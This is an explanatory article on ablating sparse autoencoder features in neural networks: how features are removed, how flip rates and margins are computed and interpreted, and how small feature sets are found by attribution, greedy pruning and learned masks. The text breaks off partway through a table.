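# Ablating sparse autoencoder features to test what causes a model's answer, and what a flip rate shows

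## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what happens when one is ablated?

Feature ablation tests which parts of a neural network's internal state its answer depends on. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, to split that internal state into components called features. They remove one or more features, let the rest of the network run, and check whether the answer changes. A changed answer is called a flip, and the flip rate is the share of tested inputs that produce one. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Most of the experiments use language models, and a few use networks that process images.

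A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's internal state is one list of numbers per token, called the activation vector and written x below. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, each vector has 2,304 entries. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so x is a running total of what the network has computed at that token. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and later layers work only from these totals.

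Single entries of x are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE instead learns directions, which are particular combinations of all the entries. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers rated SAE features in a small model as significantly easier to interpret than single entries.

### The decomposition

An SAE rewrites the activation vector as a sum:

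x = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + e

Each dᵢ is a direction, a unit vector that is the same for every input. Each fᵢ is a strength, a non-negative number that the SAE computes for each x. The bias b is a constant vector. The reconstruction error e is whatever the other terms leave out, so the equation holds exactly even if the SAE is poor.

The dictionary has more directions than the vector x has entries. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 features for 2,304 entries, and SAEs for the older model GPT-2 with 32,000 features for 768 entries. Each feature also has a second vector, which the SAE multiplies with x to compute the feature's strength. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore treats a feature as a pair: an encoder direction that determines when the feature is active, and a decoder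 direction (the dᵢ above) that it contributes to the sum. The two directions can differ, so a feature's strength is not simply the amount of x along dᵢ.

On any one token most strengths are exactly zero, because the SAE is trained to reproduce x closely while using few features. Early SAEs kept the number small by setting negative strengths to zero and adding a training penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that this penalty also shrinks the strengths that remain. If a feature's recorded strength is too low, the missing part ends up in e, and ablating the feature does not remove it. Gao and colleagues instead kept only the k largest strengths and set the others to zero. Google's recent SAEs, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*, learn a threshold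 for each feature and set strengths below it to zero, with a training penalty on the number of active features. The target is 10 to 150 active features per token, from dictionaries of 16,000 to a million.

Sparsity greatly reduces the number of features worth removing, because a feature with strength zero contributes nothing to x. If about 100 of 16,000 features are active on a token, less than one per cent of the dictionary is worth removing there. Some SAEs are much denser. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on one layer of an image model and found 552 of 6,144 features active on an average image patch.

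People label features after training, because training itself gives them no meaning. They usually collect inputs on which a feature is strong and describe what those inputs have in common; Marks and colleagues also looked at what a feature causes the model to predict. Language models now write most of these descriptions. Liu and colleagues took theirs, which they call noisy, from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. One feature of Llama-3.1-8B is described there as "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences". For an image model, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, also gave the labelling model similar-looking patches on which the feature was zero, so that it could identify the difference.

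A feature with a sensible label can still be inactive on some tokens the label describes. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on most tokens beginning with S. Its strength is zero on the token "short", where a separate feature for that word is active instead. The ablation calculation uses only feature strengths and directions, not labels.

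The dictionary also depends on the SAE's random starting point, so two SAEs trained on the same activations from different starting points learn different features. Li paired each feature with its closest counterpart in a second SAE, removed each in turn, and compared the resulting changes in the image model's output. The two changes nearly matched for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that in the simple case where all activations lie on a single line, infinitely many SAEs reproduce them perfectly, and that for some pairs of these SAEs, no active direction in one is close to any active direction in the other. An ablation therefore removes a component of the activation as one particular SAE divides it up.

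### Subtracting a feature, or passing on the decoded sum

The simplest way to ablate feature i is to subtract its contribution from the original activation:

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

The later layers then run on x′. Removing a whole set of features means subtracting all their contributions together. Liu and colleagues did this, as did Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a larger Gemma model. Chanin and colleagues describe ablation as running x through the SAE, setting fᵢ to zero, adding up what is left and putting e back. This gives the same vector because putting e back restores everything except fᵢdᵢ.

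Alternatively, the researcher can set fᵢ to zero and pass on only the decoded sum, without e. The later layers then receive x − fᵢdᵢ − e. This removes both fᵢdᵢ and e, and e is lost even if the researcher ablates no feature.

That loss can be large. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and replaced the activation with the decoded sum, leaving every feature in place. GPT-4's prediction loss rose to the level they would expect of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a common measure that compares this damage with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Almost any SAE scores well on that measure because zeroing the activation is so destructive. Marks and colleagues, who treat the errors as separate components of the network, found that removing the errors in the residual stream "severely disrupts the model".

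The decoded sum in Tiwari and colleagues' SAE has an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activation, which implies an error vector at least 45% as long as the activation. The features they removed in their main test made up 5.7% of the activation's length. If they had passed on the decoded sum alone, the error would have been several times larger than the intervention. They avoided this by subtracting the features' contribution from the original activation.

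*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear formula applied to the activation predicts about half of the error vector e. At least that part has structure, which counts against treating e as noise that the later layers ignore. Dropping the error does not always make the model worse. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a type of SAE whose decoded sums gave better next-token predictions than the original activations once the SAE used 56 or more features per token. An improvement is as much of a problem for an ablation study as a loss, because an answer may change for reasons unrelated to the removed feature. Anyone who passes on the decoded sum therefore has to compare the ablated run with a run that uses the full decoded sum, not with the untouched model.

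### A worked example

Take an activation with only two entries and an SAE with two active features. Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with strengths 2 and 1, no bias, and error (0.1, −0.1). Then

x = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, −0.1) = (2.7, 0.7)

The table shows what the later layers receive after each operation. Projection, in the last row, removes the entire component of x along d₁, whatever its source.

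| Operation | Result | Change from x |
|---|---|---|
| Decode without the error, remove nothing | (2.6, 0.8) | (−0.1, +0.1) |
| Subtract feature 1 | (0.7, 0.7) | (−2, 0) |
| Decode without feature 1 and without the error | (0.6, 0.8) | (−2.1, +0.1) |
| Project out the direction d₁ | (0, 0.7) | (−2.7, 0) |

Subtraction removes exactly the 2 units that the SAE assigns to feature 1. Decoding without the error also removes e, which accounts for the extra (−0.1, +0.1).

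Projection removes all 2.7 units that x has along d₁, but only 2 of those come from feature 1. Another 0.6 comes from feature 2, whose direction partly overlaps with d₁, and the last 0.1 comes from the error. Some overlap is unavoidable in a real SAE because 16,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Projection therefore tests whether the model depends on anything along a direction, which is broader than testing whether it depends on one feature.

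These differences can decide whether the answer flips. Suppose the later layers produce "True" whenever the first entry is above 0.65, and "False" otherwise. The original activation gives "True", and so does the decoded sum with nothing removed. Subtracting feature 1 leaves the first entry at 0.7, so the answer is still "True". Decoding without feature 1 and without the error leaves it at 0.6, which flips the answer, though removing either one alone does not. Projection also flips it. A flip rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which operation produced it. Subtraction is the cleanest choice for a question about a single feature.

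### Zero, mean and patching ablation

So far, removing a feature has meant bringing its strength down to zero. More generally, a researcher picks a replacement strength g and changes the activation to x + (g − fᵢ)dᵢ. Three choices of g are common:

- Zero ablation sets the feature's strength to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the feature's average strength over a collection of inputs.
- Patching ablation sets it to the strength that the same feature has on a second, contrasting input.

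Marks and colleagues use all three methods. To illustrate patching, they take two inputs, "The teacher" and "The teachers", which the model should continue with "is" and "are" respectively. They run the model on the singular input but give one component the value it has on the plural input, then measure how far the model's preference shifts from "is" towards "are". When they have only a single input and no natural contrast, they set the component to zero instead.

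In the two-dimensional example, if feature 1 has an average strength of 0.5, mean ablation yields (1.2, 0.7), while zero ablation yields (0.7, 0.7). If a feature is inactive on the present input but active on others, its average is positive, so mean ablation adds some of the feature instead of removing it. An advantage of zero ablation is that nearly every feature is zero on most inputs, though zero may still be an unusual value for this feature in this context.

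### What question the ablation answers

Researchers ablate a feature to test whether the model would have given the same answer without it. A feature that is active whenever the model answers "True" may not contribute to that answer. Tiwari and colleagues make the same point about linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations: a probe can extract information from x that the model does not use. Ablation changes x, and Marks and colleagues distinguish this intervention from observation with notation from the theory of causation, writing do(a = 0) for a component that the experimenter sets to zero.

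Here, "without" a feature means that the input text and everything the network computed before the edit stay the same, and only the later layers recompute. This differs from removing the concept from the text, which would alter many features in many layers, and from asking how a model would behave if it had never learned the feature. When researchers remove several features together, the result applies to the set as a whole, as Liu and colleagues say of their own experiments.

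Ablations also differ in where they are made. Tiwari and colleagues subtracted features in one layer, layer 20, and at one token, the last of the prompt, from which the model produces "True" or "False". Liu and colleagues subtracted features in every layer and at every token except the first. Activations at the first token are unusually large, and attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, relies on that token in a special way, so an edit there would mostly have measured damage to attention. SAEs are also trained on different points within a layer. Removing a feature from a sublayer's output removes only what that sublayer has just added, whereas removing it from the residual stream can remove contributions from all earlier layers.

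Chanin and colleagues show how much an ablation's effect can depend on the layer and token where it is done. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word. At the token "short" in layer 3, ablating the feature for "short" changed the model's score for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature. By around layer 18, attention has copied the spelling information to the final token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. From that layer on, ablations at the word's own token have little effect, even though the answer still depends on the spelling.

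## How is a flip rate calculated, and what moves it?

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and in the simplest setting it outputs the token with the highest one. For an input x on which the unmodified model answers a, the margin m(x) is the logit of a minus the logit of its strongest rival. It starts out positive, because a is the model's answer. The researcher ablates the features and recomputes the margin as m′(x), still for answer a but against whichever rival is now strongest. If m′(x) is negative, a rival has overtaken a and the answer has flipped. Over N inputs,

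flip rate = (number of inputs with m′(x) < 0) / N

When there are only two possible answers, the sign of one logit difference shows which one the model prefers. Tiwari and colleagues compute logit(True) − logit(False) and count a flip whenever the sign changes. With more answers, the choice of margin affects which flips are detected. For multiple-choice questions, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, subtract the strongest wrong answer's logit from the correct answer's. The sign of this margin shows only whether the model is right, so it stays negative when the model switches from one wrong answer to another, and they count those flips separately.

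Exact ties between the top two tokens can also create flips, because any tiny edit can break a tie. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) studied 19 open models and found such ties at a median of 1.16% of positions. They occur because the models' 16-bit number format rounds the logits, so Felicio recomputed the logits at higher precision before analysing margins.

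### Choices behind the number

The same experiment can yield several flip rates, depending on what the researcher counts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited one SAE feature at a time in two small Gemma 3 models, on the test questions where that feature was strongest, up to ten per feature. Each question went through five edits: zero ablation, mean ablation and three increases in the feature's strength. For edits at the question's tokens, their selected features produced 41 flips in 21,110 edited runs, or 0.19%. If we count each pairing of a feature with a question only once, at most 18 of 4,222 pairs flipped under any of the edits, or 0.43%. Both rates come from questions where the feature was unusually strong, and both combine ablations with increases in the feature's strength.

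Many studies keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly at the start, which usually lowers the flip rate. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) stored language models' weights with fewer bits and counted the answers that changed. On a set of exam questions, one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of the answers that had been correct and 13.2% of those that had been wrong. Their headline flip rates leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20% to 40% to the totals on multiple-choice tasks.

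Researchers also differ in how they read the answer. In a forced choice, they compare only the logits of the permitted answers, such as A to D, at the next token. This always produces an answer, even if the ablated model would have written something else. Other researchers let the model write, then extract the answer from its text. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores often misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write, and that they depend more on the prompt's format. A forced-choice flip may therefore leave the written answer unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking that the ablated model still output either "True" or "False", which it always did.

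The flip rate also depends on how many features are removed, but removing more does not always flip more answers. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features in order of estimated importance, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the last features pushed the margin the other way. A rate measured at only one set size can therefore be high just because that size happened to fall near a peak.

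Finally, the researcher can remove the same set of features for every input or choose a separate set for each. Using the same set tests a general claim about those features. Separate sets will usually flip more answers because each is chosen for its own input, but the flip rate then partly measures how good the search for features is. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) compares the two approaches for attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. It tests the heads with the largest average effect across many patient notes against heads ranked separately for each note.

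### Why the starting margins matter

Suppose an ablation lowers the margin by 1.0 on every input. Four inputs with margins of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 3.0 give a flip rate of 50%, because the first two margins fall below zero. Four inputs with margins of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 give a flip rate of 0%, even though the feature has the same effect on them.

More generally, if ablation lowers every margin by δ, the flip rate is the share of inputs whose margin was below δ. For a small δ this is roughly ρδ, where ρ is the density of margins just above zero, so doubling the number of inputs with such margins doubles the flip rate. Felicio derives a similar formula for compressed models but replaces δ with half the average size of the shift, because compression raises margins about as often as it lowers them. On five collections of text, the measured flip rates were between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted ones.

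This also explains Dutta and colleagues' result. In the uncompressed Llama-2-70B, the top option's probability was 0.76 higher than the second's when the model was right and 0.43 higher when it was wrong, so the wrong answers were easier to flip. Margins probably explain much of the variation between topics in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, where removing the same 16 features flipped 24% of answers about Spanish–English translations and none about classes of animals.

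Large changes in the margin can also produce few flips. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested features chosen by HalluSAE, a method for detecting false answers, at the last token of the prompt. Editing these features moved the margin by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.24 for randomly chosen active features, but flipped only 0.47% of answers, compared with 0.59% for the random ones. In both cases, the probability of the correct answer changed by only about half a percentage point on average. This suggests that most of the large shifts occurred on questions where the model already strongly favoured one option.

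### What continuous measures keep and lose

The obvious remedy is to report how far the output moved as well as whether the answer changed. Three common measures are the change in margin, the change in the answer's probability, and the KL divergence. KL divergence compares the full output distributions before ablation (p) and after it (q) by summing p·ln(p/q) over all tokens. The table applies the same drop of 1.0 to each margin in the example, for a model with only two possible answers.

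| Margin before | Margin after | Flip? | Fall in the answer's probability (points) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.6 | yes | 24.4 | 0.123 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | yes | 24.0 | 0.117 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | no | 19.5 | 0.090 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | no | 15.0 | 0.067 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | no | 7.2 | 0.031 |
| 4.0 | 3.0 | no | 2.9 | 0.012 |

Only the change in margin is the same for both groups of inputs. The average fall in probability is 19 points in the first group and 11 in the second, and the average KL divergence is 0.090 and 0.050, respectively. These two measures have no threshold, but like the flip rate, they depend on the model's margin before ablation.

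The change in margin is the best default for comparing features. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it most when measures disagree, because a model's components add to its logits more or less directly. But general damage that makes the model less confident in all its answers also shrinks the margin. Positive and negative changes can also cancel in the average. For the selected features of Nourbakhsh and colleagues at the question tokens, the mean change was 0.002, while the mean absolute change was 0.158. Finally, a reader can't tell from an average shift of 1.0 whether any answer changed.

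One compromise is to divide the fall in margin by the starting margin, as *Characterize Then Distill* does. A value above 1 then means a flip. In the example, the input with margin 0.4 scores 2.5 and the input with margin 4 scores 0.25. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise prefers a fractional fall in the logit difference to the share of flipped predictions. The fraction becomes very large when the starting margin is close to zero, so a median is safer than a mean.

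Probabilities are easier to understand, but they compress differences near 0% and 100%. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a token's probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, a change of less than one percentage point, but its logit has to rise by 9.22. The choice of metric can also affect where researchers look for a mechanism. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that one token position in GPT-2 XL looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

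KL divergence covers every token, including ones unrelated to the question. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether the ablation helped or hurt the original answer. Flips grow roughly as the square root of KL, because a small disturbance of size ε changes margins in proportion to ε and KL in proportion to ε². The conversion factor is not fixed, however, and Felicio found that it varied fourfold between models and texts.

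Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, worked much better for compressed models, with a median of 1.05 flips per unit of total variation. There is no reason to expect the same ratio from an ablation that consistently pushes against one answer. In the two-answer example, total variation equals the fall in probability, so it averages 0.19 in the first group, which has a flip rate of 0.50, and 0.11 in the second, which has a flip rate of 0.

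Flip rates remain useful because people often care about whether the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider yes-or-no measures reasonable for confirming a finished hypothesis, but poor for finding which components contribute. If an answer has a margin of 2.2 and five features each add 0.5 to it, removing any one of them doesn't flip the answer. Removing them one after another flips it at the fifth, which then looks decisive although it contributed no more than the others. Flip rates can miss small effects in the same way. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing single features slightly lowered an image classifier's evidence without flipping any prediction.

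### Four flips out of ten

Small samples can also be a serious problem, as a study of AI agents shows. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) aimed to detect, before an agent acts, whether its next step requires an external tool such as a search or a calculator. They converted activations from two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, into SAE features. For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict from those features the probability that a tool is needed. They then set the highest-ranked features to zero on ten held-out steps per model and ran the probe again.

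| Model | Features removed | Decisions flipped | Mean change in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 3 of 10 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10 | 4 of 10 | 43.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 4 of 10 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 0 of 10 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 0 of 10 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 200 | 1 of 10 | 14.6 |

Each flip is a change in the probe's decision. The language model never ran on the altered activations, so the experiment cannot show whether the agent would have called a different tool, or none. Tatsat and Shater state this limit and leave interventions on the model's own behaviour to future work. Because the probe is linear, ablating a feature subtracts that feature's strength times its weight from the probe's score, so the flips show which features the probe relies on.

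They conclude that the signal is concentrated in a few features for GPT-OSS and more spread out for Gemma. At least some of this contrast may come from differences between the two probes. The GPT-OSS probe used 200 features and a training penalty (the lasso) that favours putting weight on few of them, while the Gemma probe used 2,000 features and a penalty that tends to share weight among related ones. Ten features are 5% of the GPT-OSS probe's inputs, and 200 are 10% of the Gemma probe's.

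Ten steps are also very few. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying flip rates compatible with an observed share p̂ of n inputs:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval runs from about 17% to 69% for 4 of 10, and from about 2% to 40% for 1 of 10. These ranges overlap widely. By Fisher's exact test, a split at least this uneven would arise about 30% of the time if both rates were equal. The probability changes are better evidence than the flip counts that the two probes differ.

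Even 0 flips in 10 trials is compatible with a true flip rate of up to 28%. The usual interval, based on the normal distribution, would have zero width for that result, a failure that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes for small evaluations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes.

The formula assumes independent inputs, but steps from the same agent run share much of their text, and repeated edits to one question share all of it. In the study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, editing the selected features at the question tokens corrected a wrong answer 16 times, but those flips came from only six feature-question pairs. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which studied language models playing games, found that accounting for shared prompts made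 the intervals for single models about four times wider.

### Which way the answers flip

A total flip rate also doesn't show which way answers changed. Dutta and colleagues found that in some compressed models, up to 13.6% of answers had flipped but accuracy had barely changed, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. An ablation that changes answers in both directions needs a different explanation from one that always pushes the model towards the same answer.

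Raw counts of flips in each direction can mislead when the model gives one answer far more often before ablation. Suppose it answers "True" to 90 of 100 statements and "False" to the rest, and ablation flips a tenth of each group. Nine answers flip from "True" to "False" and one flips the other way, even though the ablation favours neither direction. Tiwari and colleagues' model started with "True" on 710 of 800 statements, so most of its flips would go towards "False" even without a directed effect. Dividing each count by the number of inputs that started with the answer being flipped corrects for this imbalance.

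Equal rates do not guarantee an undirected effect, because the rates also depend on the starting margins. If the "False" answers started with smaller margins, a disturbance with no preferred direction would flip a larger share of them. The average change in logit(True) − logit(False), calculated separately for inputs that started as "True" and as "False", shows the direction of the effect without depending on which answers flipped.

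## How are small ablation sets found, and in what sense are they minimal?

Removing one feature rarely changes an answer, as the single-feature ablations in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* illustrate. Researchers therefore look for sets of features that flip the answer when removed together. They prefer small sets, because the claim that an answer depends on five particular features is more specific and easier to check than the same claim about 500.

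Testing every possible set is infeasible. If 100 features are active on a token, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets, or about 10³⁰, and testing each one requires a separate run of the later layers. Limiting the size makes the search practical only for very small sets. At a thousand runs per second, testing all 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples would take about three minutes, but testing all 17 trillion sets of ten would take about 550 years. An experiment that removes features at many tokens and layers has far more candidate sets.

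The usual shortcut is to rank the features by estimated effect, ablate them starting with the largest until the answer flips, and then restore any whose ablation is not needed for the flip.

### Attribution scores

An attribution score estimates how much removing a feature would change the output, without actually removing it. The simplest one multiplies the feature's strength by a gradient:

Aᵢ = fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ

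Here ∂m/∂fᵢ is the rate at which the margin m changes with the feature's strength fᵢ. If that rate stayed constant as fᵢ fell to zero, removing the feature would lower the margin by exactly Aᵢ. Features with positive scores support the answer, and those with negative scores count against it. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all features at once. For patching ablation, Marks and colleagues use the difference between the feature's strengths on the two inputs in place of fᵢ, which takes one more forward pass.

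The estimate fails when the gradient changes along the way. Suppose a feature has strength 2 and adds min(f, 1) to the margin, so that any strength above 1 has the same effect. At strength 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the score, but removing the feature lowers the margin by 1. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several strengths between zero and the actual one:

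Aᵢ = fᵢ · (1/N) Σₖ ∂m/∂fᵢ, evaluated at strength k·fᵢ/N for k = 0, …, N − 1

Marks and colleagues use N = 10. In the example, the ten strengths are 0, 0.2, and so on up to 1.8. The gradient is 1 at the five strengths below 1 and 0 at the others, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. Integrated gradients takes more computation than the simple score, and the amount grows with N and the number of layers. Marks and colleagues found the simple score accurate for most SAE features but too low in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did significantly better.

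They then kept the features whose average score was above a threshold in absolute value. On a task of matching verbs to their subjects, removing only a few of these features eliminated the performance of Gemma-2-2B and of Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. Removing neurons instead of features had the same effect only after hundreds were removed in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

Ranking features by the absolute value of their contribution works poorly when the aim is to flip the answer, because it also selects features whose removal strengthens the answer. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) compared ways of ranking neurons and attention channels in a GPT-2-sized model. The comparison used the fall in the answer's logit divided by the average change in all other logits. For sets of 16 components, this ratio was 5.1 when the ranking kept the sign of each contribution, 2.9 when it used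 absolute values, and 3.0 when it used activation size.

### Can ordinary activations replace gradients?

Many researchers rank features without gradients. They record feature strengths on ordinary prompts and score each feature by how it varies with the behaviour, using correlations, differences between group averages or the coefficients of a linear probe. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such scores generally cannot determine what an intervention will do.

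They argue that ordinary prompts reveal how the output behaves only along the directions in which their activations differ. If a function from activations to outputs fits all the observed data, it will fit equally well after adding a term that is zero on every observed activation but grows along a direction in which the prompts never differ. Every discovery score stays the same, but the effect of an edit along that direction can take any value. The problem is hard to avoid with small samples. Guo and colleagues evaluated prompts in groups of at most 11, whose activations can differ in at most ten directions out of thousands. Gradients avoid this problem because they come from the model itself.

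Guo and colleagues also derive an exact identity for the gap between a linear probe and an intervention. Let ρ be the change in output that the probe's slope implies for an edit. Let α be the average change that the gradients predict, which for zero ablation is the average attribution score with its sign reversed. Then

ρ − α = s + c − e

- The Stein residual s comes from the difference between the slope fitted across prompts and the model's average local gradient.
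- The omitted-variable term c comes from a mismatch between what varies with the probe's reading and what the edit changes.
- The edit-gradient covariance e arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more, or less, sensitive to it. It is zero for an edit that is the same on every prompt, but zero ablation removes more where the feature is stronger.

For an example of c, suppose two entries of the activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Editing the first entry alone doesn't change the output, even though a probe on that entry fits perfectly and implies that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1.

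Guo and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting numbers. When they ablated single features, the gradient had predicted the direction of change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scores below 50% largely because it reads only the last token. It predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues count that as a miss.

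Guo and colleagues then compared rules for choosing whole sets. Each rule selected up to ten features per task, which they removed together on prompts they had not used to compute the attribution scores. Sets chosen by attribution moved the answer's log-probability by 0.31 to 2.17 standard deviations on average, depending on the model, compared with less than 0.03 for sets chosen by probe coefficient. The table shows attribution's lead over each alternative, averaged over 28 combinations of model and task. FDFI is an importance measure that allows for dependence between features.

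| Alternative rule | Average lead of attribution (standard deviations) | Combinations where attribution led |
|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in group averages | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

The lead over FDFI is uncertain. Its 95% interval, which allows for the choice of tasks, runs from −0.18 to 1.44, and FDFI was ahead on Gemma-2-2B. Guo and colleagues also designed the comparison after seeing their main results.

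These effects are large, but they may not be flips. The attribution rule picked the set with the largest predicted effect in either direction. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the ten selected features raised the probability of "Turkish" from 35% to 46%. A search for flips has to rank features by how much their removal lowers the margin, not by the size of the effect.

### Removing features until the answer flips

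The model has to run again after each removal because the effects of features do not simply add. Summing the scores and stopping when the total exceeds the margin is therefore unreliable. For a prompt that asks for Italy's most widely spoken language, Guo and colleagues predicted from gradients that removing one set of ten features would raise the answer's log-probability by 0.32 standard deviations, but it fell by 0.07. In Oskin's model, removing a set lowered the answer's logit by only 42% to 50% of the members' summed contributions, because the remaining components compensated for the rest.

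In an example where the effects of removing features add, an answer has a margin of 2.0. Removing feature a lowers the margin by 1.2, b by 0.9, c by 0.85 and d by 0.6, while removing e raises it by 0.7. No single removal flips the answer.

| Features removed | Total fall | Margin left | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2.10 | −0.10 | yes |
| a, c | 2.05 | −0.05 | yes |
| a, d | 1.80 | 0.20 | no |
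| b, c | 1.75 | 0.25 | no |
| b, c, d | 2.35 | −0.35 | yes |
| a, b, e | 1.40 | 0.60 | no |
| a, b, c, d | 3.55 | −1.55 | yes |

Feature a ranks first by signed score and b ranks second. Removing both flips the answer, and restoring either one undoes the flip, so the search ends with {a, b}. But removing {a, c} or {b, c, d} also flips the answer, and no smaller set within either one does. No feature is in all three sets. Reporting only {a, b} would suggest that the answer depends on b, although removing a and c flips it with b still in place.

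The set the search finds depends on the order of pruning. Suppose the researcher removes a, b, c and d together, then restores them one at a time, removing again any whose return undoes the flip. If a is restored first, the search ends with {b, c, d}. If d is restored first and then c, it ends with {a, b}. Of the 24 possible orders, nine lead to {a, b}, nine to {a, c} and six to {b, c, d}.

One remedy is to prune several times in different orders. *LAWFUL* (2026), which looks for small circuits that preserve a behaviour, describes a search that adds the most helpful component at each step, then prunes in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. Another remedy is to choose the pruning order by estimated effect. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) does this for a model's written reasoning, deleting in each round the step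 whose removal is estimated to do the least harm. For an ablation set, the equivalent is to put back the feature that restores the least margin. In the example, this puts back d and then c, leaving {a, b} ablated. Neither remedy guarantees the smallest set.

Different searches also reach different sets in real models. Oskin looked for small sets of components that could produce a prediction when all other components at that token were zeroed. Searches from two different starting points gave sets that shared 31% of their combined members, and a fifth of the pairs had no members in common.

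Feature e causes a separate problem, because removing it along with a and b restores the original answer. A longer list of removed features can therefore fail to flip an answer that a shorter one flips. This rules out bisection, a faster method that tests a list of middle length and then searches only the shorter or only the longer lists. Suppose errors in the scores produce the order a, b, e, c, d. Bisection might first test {a, b, e}, find no flip and discard everything shorter. It would then return {a, b, e, c}, which is twice the necessary size. Oskin tested the lengths in order from the shortest and stopped at the first flip. The shortest list that changed the prediction had a median of 13 components, out of 46,080 in the model. For some predictions, no list caused a flip.

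### Learned masks

A mask replaces the step-by-step search with an optimisation. Each feature gets a weight aᵢ between 0, which leaves it in place, and 1, which removes it. For a search for flips, a natural objective is to minimise

m(x − Σ aᵢfᵢdᵢ) + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the margin after the partial removal, and the second adds a penalty of λ for every feature removed. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so it can take into account features that matter only in combination, which a ranking of single features would miss.

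Some mask weights end up between 0 and 1, so the researcher has to round them and run the actual ablation, which may not flip the answer even if the partial removal did. The size of the set also depends on λ and on the cut-off for rounding. A mask selects features only for what its objective measures. Tiwari and colleagues fitted theirs to reproduce the score of a linear probe, which is a different goal from finding what changes the model's answer. Gradient descent can also produce a larger set than necessary, so the set needs the same pruning as one found by greedy search.

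### Four meanings of "minimal"

A set of features whose removal flips the answer can be minimal in several senses, some of them very weak. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four for circuits, which are parts of a network that still behave like the whole when everything else is held at fixed values. The definitions require only a yes-or-no test on sets, so they also apply to ablation. There, the test is whether removing the set flips the answer, and putting a feature back corresponds to deleting a component from a circuit.

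| Notion | What must hold for a set that flips the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Putting back at least one particular feature undoes the flip | {a, b, d} |
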